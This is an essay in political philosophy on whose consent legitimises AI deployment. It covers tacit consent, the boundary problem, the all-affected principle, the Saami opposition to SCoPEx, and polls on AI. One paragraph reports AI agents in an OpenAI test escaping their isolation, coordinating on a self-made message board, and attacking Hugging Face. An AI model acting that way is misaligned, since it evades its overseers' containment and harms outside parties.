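# Whose Consent Counts When a Public Is Divided on AI Deployment

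## What it means to say that the public consents

In debates over artificial intelligence, public consent is the idea that a company or government needs the agreement of the people an AI system will affect before building or releasing it. Defenders of the AI companies treat the popularity of chatbots as evidence of that agreement, while campaigners against the companies point to polls and petitions to show that the public objects. Political philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about how a whole people can agree to anything when some of its members refuse, and their distinctions help in judging these claims.

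The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a prominent recent appeal to public consent. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched it on October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would not lift the prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in".

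The signatories are politically mixed. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice and the papal AI advisor Paolo Benanti, according to the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures when he wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later reported more than 50,000. The count on the institute's own page then passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

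The organizers did not say how to measure buy-in or which public they meant, and people have interpreted the term differently. The announcement itself replaces "public buy-in" with "broad public consent" a few paragraphs later, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, treated a poll of Americans as a poll of "humanity". A signatory writing in *The perpetual technological cage* wanted a global consensus, because everyone shares the risks but only some people will benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembered hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which makes buy-in something a company obtains by marketing.

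Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thought the vagueness was a serious fault. In an exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, he argued that any workable version of the prohibition would be much less pleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anybody had defined "child" or "labor". This seems right as a defense of petitions. But Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply ruled out superintelligence forever. The "until proven safe" condition bothered him, and the same worry applies to the condition that the public agree. If the prohibition ends when the public agrees, somebody has to determine when that has happened, which a permanent ban would not require.

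### Consent, authorization, acquiescence and approval

In the strict sense, consent is one person's informed, voluntary and revocable permission for something that would otherwise wrong that person. Surgery, for example, would be an assault without the patient's consent. To give it, she must know what the surgeon proposes and what could go wrong, and be competent to weigh that information. She must also be free to refuse without being punished, and to change her mind at least while the operation can still be stopped.

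Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as granting another person a special right to act in an area where normally only the consenter is free to act. He notes that people can consent insincerely but not unintentionally. The permission cannot extend beyond the area that was the consenter's to open to others.

Authorization is permission given for a whole group by a procedure entitled to decide for it, including for members who voted against. A parliament that licenses a nuclear power station authorizes it for the whole country. A villager who lives next to the station and voted for the other party has not herself consented to it, though she may have good reason to accept the result. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) sought authorization when they asked for "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails". They argued that in a democracy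 the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, so safety rules for a technology as disruptive as AGI are not enough without a public decision to go ahead.

Acquiescence is putting up with something without having agreed to it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume gave the example of the revolution of 1688, when the English political class replaced its king. Hume wrote that a majority of seven hundred men settled the change for nearly ten million. He did not doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", but they had no say in the matter, and the new regime punished anyone who refused to submit. He also saw that people come to believe a ruler has a right to rule because he has ruled for so long, and then accept him gladly. Their willingness is a result of his power, so it cannot have been the source of it.

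A survey answer records an attitude. It doesn't give anyone the right to do anything, and the respondent often knows little about what the pollster's wording would cover in practice.

One difference between these kinds of consent is what happens to a person who says no. A patient who refuses surgery does not have the operation. A voter on the losing side gets the power station anyway, although her vote counted as much as anyone else's. Any of Hume's ten million who refused would have been punished. A survey respondent's answer is recorded as part of a percentage.

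### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

The classic attempt to build a government's authority out of individual consent is John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke starts from people who are "by nature, all free, equal, and independent", and holds that nobody can come under another's political power except by his own consent. Some people do consent expressly, by a promise or an oath. Locke took this so seriously that he thought it bound a person to the society for good, unless its government dissolved or publicly cut him off. (The power to withdraw, which is part of consent as defined above, was no part of express consent for him.)

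Few people ever make such a promise, so Locke added tacit consent. In his view, anyone who uses any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws for as long as he does so, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway".

Hume replied that a person can agree tacitly only where he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance to their country by birth and have never imagined that anyone was asking them. Most of them also could not leave. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate, and Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who must either obey the captain or jump into the sea. Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but he thought it hardly ever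 does. The truest case he could find was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

Simmons made the objection more precise by asking when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will move from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. Simmons says the members have consented because they knew the chairman was asking for their agreement, they knew how to object and had a reasonable time to do so, and it was clear when that time ended. He adds that objecting must be reasonably easy and must not seriously harm the objector, so silence would not have been consent if the chairman had asked dissenters to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow.

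Living in a country fails this test almost completely. No official asks residents whether they object, there is no set period for objecting, and dissent means leaving one's home. Treating residence as consent would also imply that the subjects of every tyranny have consented to it and that all governments are legitimate.

Tacit consent still has defenders. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads it as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. This is more plausible than Locke's version, but it is of little use against people who have said they object. For example, *Do not accept*, a campaign by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, presents AI development as a set of terms that the companies have "signed you up for". It collects the names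 of people who reject those terms, and their signatures rebut any presumption that they consent.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under specified conditions, for instance if they were rational and fully informed. It can be invoked even when few people have made actual promises, because it doesn't require anyone to have done anything. For the same reason, it isn't permission. Showing that sensible people would accept an arrangement gives an argument that the arrangement is good, and that argument is equally strong whether or not anyone has heard of it.

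*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) draws a general distinction between an institution's justification and its legitimacy. Justifying an institution means answering the objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable, a good bargain for the people under it, or both. Its legitimacy is its right to decide and act, which for Simmons depends on how it has actually dealt with the particular people it rules. He borrows an example from Robert Nozick, who argued that a minimal state, one that only protects people and their property, could be justified. If somebody imposed such a state on a population by force, it might be worth having but would still have no special right to rule them.

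The same distinction applies to AI. If a laboratory secretly built a superintelligent system that cured many diseases and harmed nobody, the outcome would help justify the project, but it would not show that the laboratory had been entitled to take the risk on everyone else's behalf. OpenAI appears to accept part of this. Its *Introducing AI Futures* says that no one company or oligopoly should control the basic architecture of human society, and it makes no exception for a company with good intentions.

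Simmons's demanding test for legitimacy requires each person's consent. Many democratic theorists think that a fair procedure can confer the right to decide. Simmons also mentions a common liberal position between these two, which requires both that people would accept the arrangement under suitable conditions and that an actual majority freely consents to it. People who hold these views disagree about where legitimacy comes from, but they can all agree that good results alone do not confer it.

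### Whether using AI amounts to agreeing to it

ChatGPT had around 100 million users two months after its release in late 2022, and some people conclude that the public has already consented to what the AI companies are doing. They infer consent from use, as Locke did when he argued that anyone who travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its government.

Somebody who opens an account agrees to deal with the company on its terms, though even that agreement is often thin because few people read them. The claim requires the user to have also agreed to the company's larger project, including systems that don't exist yet, and Simmons's conditions for silent agreement aren't met there. Nobody tells users that using the product will be taken as agreement to the development of superintelligence, and there is no period for objections. Staying away from the product doesn't register a refusal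 with anyone, and the company's research continues regardless.

Simmons has another distinction that helps here. Some acts are signs of consent, which people perform in order to give it. Other acts merely "imply consent", and he lists three ways they can do so:

- The act may show that a person would have agreed if asked. This is a guess about users, and a bad one about some of them. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Statement, wants powerful AI tools developed "rapidly" and thinks superintelligence immoral.
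- The act may make no sense unless the person is ready to agree. But there is nothing senseless about translating a letter with a chatbot while hoping that nobody builds a machine that outthinks humanity.
- The act may bind a person as if she had agreed. Simmons's example is joining a game of baseball, which arguably commits a player to the umpire's calls though he never promised to accept them. Perhaps, then, someone who takes the benefits of an AI service ought to follow its rules. It would not oblige her to welcome whatever the company builds next.

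Even on Locke's own terms, the argument establishes little, because the tacit consent he describes "begins and ends with the enjoyment" and would lapse when the user closed the account.

People also vary in how freely they use AI. A person who seeks out a chatbot, knowing roughly what it is, resembles Hume's well-informed foreigner, while others are closer to the man who wakes up at sea. Dazed's *Welcome to the tech consent crisis* (2026) describes AI appearing in nearly every mainstream platform, where people were already customers. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against AI companies, cites data from Glassdoor, a job-review site, as a sign that AI grows less popular at work the longer and harder bosses push it. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), goes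 further, saying that people inside the big AI ecosystems have "no exit and no voice". That is about right for an employee whose manager requires the tool, but too strong for a hobbyist who can cancel a subscription.

The best reply gives up on consent and argues that voluntary adoption is evidence of benefit. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes this case through what people do with the technology, such as making sense of a medical bill, starting a small business or caring for an aging parent. People who keep using a tool and paying for it know their own purposes better than a critic does, and spending time and money is harder to fake than an opinion given to a pollster. Anyone who holds that the public gets nothing from AI has to explain why so many people keep choosing it. The evidence is weaker when people use a tool because it is the default or their boss requires it, but it still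 counts. It supports a justification of the products people use, but leaves open who may decide about the next system.

### Why a user cannot agree for anyone else

Even if every user gave fully informed consent that they could revoke at any time, it would cover only what was theirs to permit. Someone wearing recording glasses can agree to the recording of her own conversations, but she cannot agree on behalf of the stranger at the next table. The McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* gives the examples of a patient, a student and a job applicant, who may be subject to decisions they cannot appeal, made by a system they did not choose. In these cases the user is the hospital, school or employer, not the person with the most at stake.

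Sometimes the harm comes before there is a product to use. During an OpenAI test in 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet set up their own message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Do not accept* opens its list of terms with this episode. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and ChatGPT subscribers could not have accepted the risk on its behalf, however many of them were satisfied with the product.

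The gap is widest for a high-stakes deployment, which means building or releasing an AI system whose serious effects cannot be undone or reach people who do not use it. Users' permission does not cover effects on other people. Irreversible effects leave people unable to withdraw their consent, and they may fall on people not yet alive. Locke wrote that a man can bind himself by his promises but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity".

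### Three kinds of objector

People who refuse an AI deployment do not all object to the same thing. It is useful to ask any of them what would have to change before they dropped their objection.

Some people object to the terms on which AI is deployed. In 2025 a Japanese trade association representing Studio Ghibli and the game maker Bandai Namco, among others, complained to OpenAI about its video generator Sora 2. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI replied that it was talking to studios and had set guardrails to stop the system from generating well-known characters without the copyright owners' consent. Whether or not those guardrails were good enough, a better offer could settle this dispute. Demands that sound like bans can also be about terms. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centers, and in City Journal's account his stated purpose was to make the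 benefits "work for all of us".

Others judge the risk too high. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand that developers take proper precautions with a technology that they themselves think could well cause human extinction. A share of the profits would not address his objection, though convincing evidence of safety might.

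A principled objector opposes a deployment for moral, religious or political reasons that better terms would not remove. The conservative magazine Blaze Media separates a "material" dispute over AI, about water, electricity and jobs, from a "spiritual" one, which includes the question of whether people are creating a god. Someone who believes that they are, and that it is forbidden, has no reason to drop the objection when engineers report that the system is safe.

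People can object to AI on both safety and moral grounds. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and the scientific consensus that the Statement asks for would address only the danger. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* pointed out that the poll published with the Statement separated respondents who never wanted superhuman AI to be developed from those who wanted it only once it was safe. But respondents could have chosen "never" because they think superhuman AI is wrong or because they think it is very unlikely to be made safe, and only further questions would distinguish the two.

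### The minority that has not agreed

If the standard is consent in the strict sense, a single principled objector defeats any claim that the public has consented. Locke wrote that unanimity is "next to impossible ever to be had", because illness and business keep people away from the assembly, and because opinions vary and interests conflict wherever many people gather. He therefore argued that the majority should decide, since a community is one body, which can only move one way and must go where "the greater force carries it".

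Simmons thought that majority consent, taken by itself, contradicts the starting premise of consent theory, that only a person's own consent can bind her. He considers two explanations for why Locke and his fellow theorists accepted it. The less charitable one is that they gave up on unanimity because requiring it would have left no government legitimate. The more charitable one is that everyone at the founding of a society agreed to let the majority choose its form of government, so even the people who were outvoted had consented to the vote. But this second explanation covers only the founders. Later generations have to consent for themselves, which is why Locke had to rely so heavily on the claim that people tacitly consent by using a highway or taking lodgings.

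The people whom superintelligence would affect have never all agreed to let a majority decide whether to build it. National parliaments can authorize it on behalf of their own citizens, but a citizen who voted against it has still not consented.

Simmons mentions in a footnote that a government could be legitimate towards the people who had consented to it and not towards the rest, though as far as he knew no classic consent theorist had tried this approach. It works for a product that people can choose not to use, because the company deals only with those who agreed. A high-stakes deployment can't be divided this way, since it also affects the people who refused. Any permission to proceed despite their refusal has to come from authorization, and whoever says that the public has consented needs to name the procedure that gave the authorization and explain why that procedure was entitled to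 decide for those who refused.

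## Deciding who belongs to the public that must be asked

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a short statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore noted that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary, and asked who the "we" was.

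Anyone who claims that a public has authorized an AI deployment has to say who belongs to that public. A vote can bind the people who lost it only if somebody has already settled who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and another vote cannot solve it, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that one. In 1959 Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in federal elections, and about two-thirds of them said no. Whether that result expressed the will of the Swiss people depends on whether women belonged to the people, which was the question on the ballot.

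Landemore's answer is to start with an imperfect public and improve it. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations kept the constitutions but ended the exclusion of women. Swiss men, for example, voted in 1971 to give women the vote. This approach works for a constitution because people can amend it, but it works less well for an AI system whose effects nobody can undo, since a larger electorate ten years later would not help the people already harmed.

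### Citizens, people under the law, and everyone affected

The public could be the citizens of the country where the developer is based. Fung and Gray, who edited a book on the subject, note that many theories of democracy presume a fixed set of citizens living in a fixed territory. There are good reasons to presume this, since a state has courts, elections and the power to shut a company down, and its citizens decide many things together, so people who lose one vote may win the next. But a company's location has little to do with who bears its risks. If location determined which public to ask, a company that disliked one public could also choose another by moving.

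On a second view, everyone whom the decision legally binds should have a say. People must obey the law or be punished, so they are owed a part in making it. This explains why a foreigner who has lived in a country for twenty years has a claim to vote there and a citizen who emigrated as a baby has a weaker one. Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the principle also covers some foreigners abroad, because laws can bind them too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, binds American companies that sell in Europe.

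The bigger difficulty for AI is that people can be harmed without being commanded. A company that trains a dangerous model gives no orders to anyone in Nairobi, and neither does the American law that permits the training. Under this principle, the people of Nairobi have no claim to be asked, however badly the model might hurt them.

The all-affected principle would include them, because it holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle descends from a maxim of Roman law that what touches all should be approved by all. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes the intuition behind it, which is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business applies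 a similar idea to AI. It asks companies to stop talking about "stakeholders" and recognize "rights-holders", who include residents near data centers, workers in the data supply chain and populations exposed to wider risks.

Goodin showed that the principle includes far more people than it seems to. Suppose a government has to decide whether to license a powerful model. If it refuses, the decision mainly affects the company and its would-be customers. If it grants the license, the decision may affect the whole world. Who is affected therefore depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes, so the government can't base the electoral roll on who is actually affected. The roll has to include everyone whom any of the available options might affect. But somebody also chose those options, and different options would have affected different people. Goodin concluded that the coherent version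 of the principle includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda could affect, which is nearly everyone in the world for nearly every decision.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that this expansive reading is the only coherent one but draws the opposite lesson. People wanted the principle to draw boundaries between publics, and it can't do that if it puts everybody in every public. The critique also raises the question of why people should have equal votes if their right to vote comes from their interests, since interests in a decision are rarely equal.

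Some theorists accept unequal votes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. This makes a worldwide electorate less absurd, because a person with almost no stake would have almost no vote. But someone would have to measure the stakes before the vote, and the measurement would be as contested as the decision. People who oppose superintelligence on religious grounds would say that it affects them deeply even if it never harms them. If convictions count as stakes, everyone with a strong opinion about a hiring tool used in another country has a claim to vote on it.

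A Californian company might plan to sell a hiring tool to German employers, run driverless taxis in Lyon, and train a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) whose failure could harm people everywhere.

| Deployment | Citizens of the developer's country | People bound by the law that permits it | People it substantially affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool in Germany | Americans, hardly any of whom will apply for the jobs | People under German and EU law | Job applicants, including those abroad, and employers |
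| Driverless taxis in Lyon | Americans | Everyone who must obey French road law | Lyon's road users and taxi drivers, including commuters and visitors |
| Training a frontier model in California | Americans | People under Californian and US law | Nearly everyone alive, and people born later |

The last column uses an everyday reading of "affected". On Goodin's reading it would contain nearly everyone in all three rows.

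For the hiring tool and the taxis, the people under the local law and the people substantially affected are mostly the same, so a German or French procedure can reasonably authorize deployment, and asking Americans would make no sense. For the frontier model, the people under the local law are a small part of the people at risk.

An everyday reading needs some threshold for who counts, and the choice matters most for unlikely disasters. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be eight million deaths. Yet a rule that counts only people who face at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of serious harm would leave everybody out. A sensible threshold has to account for the size of the harm as well as its probability.

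### One country's majority and everyone else

Which country gets to decide matters more because attitudes toward AI differ between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In Singapore, 81 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76 percent in Indonesia, compared with 39 percent in Great Britain and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest share in any country surveyed. About two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60 percent of respondents in India, Mexico and Nigeria expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed.

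These questions are about AI products, jobs and regulators, so we can't learn from them whether Singaporeans would accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research. But the answers do make it hard to treat one country's opinion as the world's, and Americans are among the publics most skeptical of AI.

Suppose that 60 percent of Americans approved a training run that carried a small risk of global disaster. Congress could authorize it for Americans, but they are about 4 percent of the world's population. People elsewhere have not empowered Congress to take such a risk for them, and they don't seem eager to. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 percent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the European Union and 27 percent for China.

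A defender of national decisions can reply that governments affect foreigners all the time. American interest rates matter a great deal in Mexico, and few people think Mexicans should vote on them. This is a fair point about ordinary policies, because other governments can soften their effects or respond with policies of their own. It is much weaker when a policy risks a disaster that would leave other governments unable to respond.

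Rules against cross-border harm can also protect outsiders without giving them a vote. When fumes from a Canadian smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State, an international tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. It ordered compensation and controls on the smelter. Similarly, a country could be free to accept AI risks for itself as long as it kept them within its borders. Containing the risks would be feasible for driverless taxis, but perhaps not for a frontier model.

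The all-affected principle doesn't always favor caution. If Americans banned a system that would have produced a cancer drug, a cancer patient in Jakarta would be affected, and would have the same claim to vote on the ban as on a decision to license the system. The two cases differ under consent in the strict sense, because a developer needs her permission to put her in danger but usually not to leave a product unbuilt.

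### The demand for humanity's consent

Some opponents of superintelligence conclude that nobody may build it without the agreement of humanity as a whole. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) attributes this argument to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Rost's reference list gives Aguirre's essay the subtitle "ASI without humanity's consent is theft" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but the real subtitle is about closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and what to build instead. Both works mainly argue against building superintelligence at all, so the attribution is no reason to expect a procedure for asking humanity.

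According to the consent argument, exposing people to a serious risk of death wrongs them unless they, or some body entitled to decide for them, permit it. A failed superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk, and no existing body is entitled to decide for everyone, so the developer would need everyone's permission. The claim about existing bodies is the strongest, since there is no world parliament and the UN General Assembly cannot license anything. The first claim needs a limit, because motorists and airlines put strangers at slight risk every day without asking. The argument therefore depends on the risk being far greater than ordinary risks, as its supporters believe it is.

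The obvious reply is that such a demand gives every country a veto, since in practice governments would sign for humanity and all of them would have to agree. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, could stop a project that everyone else wanted, or sell its agreement. A dictator could refuse or agree against his subjects' wishes. *Dimming the midnight sun? (2023)*, a study of a dispute over climate technology, describes a similar demand for global consensus as "an impossibly high bar" that amounts to outright rejection.

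This is convincing as an objection to unanimity. Someone who wants superintelligence banned may not mind that a single refusal would be enough to block it, but then it would be clearer to call the demand a prohibition than a condition that developers might one day meet. Rejecting a veto for every country doesn't give any one country the right to decide for the rest. A treaty among most countries, for example, would not require giving every country a veto or letting one country decide for all.

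Landemore proposes that AI companies first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months and break down the results by region. Slower human deliberation would follow, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She expects priorities to differ by region, for instance with more emphasis on individual privacy in the West and on development in Africa and India. She concedes that the consultation would have limited legitimacy if the people it reached were unrepresentative of humanity. It would also tend to miss people who don't use chatbots, even though they would share the risk.

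### Children and people not yet born

Children are citizens, they live under the law, and AI will affect them for longer than it will affect today's voters. They therefore belong to the public on all three views, but almost no electorate includes them. Parents usually decide for them, but only have authority to do what serves the child. A parent can agree to surgery that a child needs, but it is much less clear that she can accept, on the child's behalf, a gamble that mainly benefits other people.

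Future people cannot be asked for their consent. They don't yet belong to a public defined by citizenship, but if the public includes everyone affected, they may outnumber everyone alive. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö distinguishes theorists who would give all affected people an equal chance of taking part from those who would give people influence in proportion to their stake. He thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is a way of adding up interests. On that view, a ten-year-old should have more influence over an irreversible decision than an eighty-year-old, and future generations together might outweigh all living voters. Living people would have to vote on their behalf, and would disagree about how.

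Goodin's circularity also arises in a more severe form, because the decision partly determines who will ever exist. If a deployment ended humanity, the people it prevented from being born would never exist to be wronged, and philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss to anyone. In practice, a government can appoint someone to speak for later generations, as Wales does with its Future Generations Commissioner. Such an official can make the government answer for its effects on those generations but cannot consent on their behalf.

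### A balloon flight over northern Sweden

In 2021, the boundary problem stopped the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a Harvard project to study how particles behave about 20 kilometers up. Its results would have informed research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space.

The researchers planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in the Swedish part of the Saami homeland. Frank Keutsch's research team, the Keutsch Group, said the flight would have tested the balloon's steering, power and communications and released no particles. The team compared it to the more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights of 2019. It said it had chosen Sweden because American operators could not offer a suitable launch that summer. The Saami Council's later petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to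 shut down*, instead credits Indigenous peoples in the United States with stopping the tests there.

Harvard had appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019, and the researchers had promised not to fly without its recommendation. They had also begun contacting Swedish scientists, but nobody from the project had approached the Saami. In C2G's *An interview with Åsa Larsson Blind, Vice-President of the Saami Council* (2022), Larsson Blind recalled that the council learned of the flight in an email from Indigenous contacts abroad.

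On February 24, 2021, the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee. In *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), they complained that, as far as they knew, the project had made its agreement with the launch company without seeking permits or talking to the Swedish government, Swedish civil society or the Saami. The committee that was to decide had no Swedish member and consisted almost entirely of US citizens and residents. The groups also objected to the technology itself, writing that spraying particles could disrupt weather worldwide, that stopping abruptly could be disastrous, and that the prospect of a technical fix could weaken efforts to cut emissions. They argued that research should not advance without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

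Larsson Blind later said that the experiment was very limited and that she had not seen it as a threat to the local environment. The council objected because the flight was part of developing solar geoengineering. She said the council spoke up because the Saami would be affected by the technology too, "not because we would be more affected" than others.

The two sides disagreed about whether the decision was about flying one balloon, which affected hardly anyone, or about taking a step towards controlling the world's sunlight, which concerned everybody. The researchers had argued that no single project should have to settle who may decide on deployment, because that requirement would halt research and other fields don't face it. They had a point, since if the world must agree before any preliminary test, it may never learn whether a technology is dangerous. But the signatories were right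 that the flight was meant to make later particle releases possible. AI developers face the same dispute when they describe a training run as research and their critics describe it as a step towards superintelligence.

The committee recommended suspending the flight until it had heard Swedish and Indigenous views. The Harvard Crimson reported that the committee had announced a "listening-based engagement activity" in Sweden and that the project team expected a delay until 2022. In June 2021, more than 30 Indigenous organizations joined the council in asking Harvard to end the project. David Keith, one of the project's founders, said that in a public battle between Harvard and Indigenous peoples "we can't proceed".

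The balloon never flew. The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and in March 2024 Shaw and Stock announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment. They gave no reason, so it is safer to credit the Saami Council with stopping the Kiruna flight than with ending the whole project. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, however, attributed the failure to carry out field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. In its closing statement, which Lockley (2024) forwarded as *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, the committee recommended clear decision points before any launch and thorough engagement with people living near the site.

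### Free, prior and informed consent

Campaigners said the Kiruna plan violated the Saami right to free, prior and informed consent. This right requires a government or developer to explain a project to an Indigenous people and seek their agreement, without pressure, before approving it. Cooper's *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment* traces its legal basis to the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and an International Labour Organization convention, and notes that no universal standards exist for carrying it out. It is closer to authorization than to consent in the strict sense, because a people's representatives give it for all its members.

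Cooper describes two ways to read the standard. It may require only consultation, which can become a box-ticking exercise, or it may transfer part of the power to decide. The declaration's wording supports something in between, with a veto in a few cases but no general one. For projects that affect Indigenous lands, Article 32 requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, but it does not specify what happens if the answer is no. A people may not be relocated, nor hazardous materials stored on its land, without its consent.

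In practice, the result depends heavily on politics. Norway built the Storheia wind farm over the objections of Saami reindeer herders, and the turbines kept running even after the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the license violated the herders' rights. No court was involved at Kiruna, but *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes what the Saami obtained there as effectively the kind of veto that Indigenous peoples have sought for decades against mines and other extractive projects.

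The same study describes two experiments that did seek Indigenous agreement. Near the Great Barrier Reef, researchers testing a way to brighten clouds got consent from the local Manduburra organization, which sent an observer. In Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia, one Haida band council approved a plan to fertilize the ocean with iron, but the other band council did not, and many Haida said the approval didn't represent the majority. A developer can ask the right community and still have trouble establishing who speaks for it.

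The standard also applies to a people's own lands and resources. It could cover a data center on Saami grazing land, much as some towns can refuse a nuclear waste site. It could not give the Saami a veto over a balloon flight in Arizona or a training run in California. The C2G interviewer asked Larsson Blind whether local people should have a greater right to refuse an experiment with global consequences. She said that all the peoples concerned, including those in the tropics, had to take part in the decision, and she did not claim a greater right for local people.

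## Reading opinion polls on AI

Once it is clear which public a claim is about, the evidence of what that public wants usually comes from opinion polls. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, relied on dozens of polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), where it wrote that American voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Two months later, the AI Policy Institute, another campaign group, used its own survey in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) to argue that most voters prefer safe deployment to a ban.

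Survey answers are evidence about whether a claim to have the public's consent is believable, but they do not amount to consent. The quality of that evidence depends on who paid for the poll, who answered it, the exact question and the answers offered. It also matters how many respondents were unsure and how strongly the others felt.

### What recent American polls have found

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24 to 28, 2026, 64 percent said so and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing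 too quickly* (2026) reports similar results from a survey conducted February 17 to 23, in which 63 percent answered "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly". In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent answered "too fast". The finding is probably sound, because pollsters using different methods and wordings got similar results.

Fewer people want AI development to stop than want it to slow down. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) gave respondents four options for what AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent chose slowing down, and 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Together, these groups made up more than three-quarters of respondents.

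People are more hostile to superintelligence than to AI in general. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and the Future of Life Institute released the results with its Statement on Superintelligence. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters favored slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favored an immediate pause. Those figures add up to well over 100 percent, so many people evidently found both policies acceptable. Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, and 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

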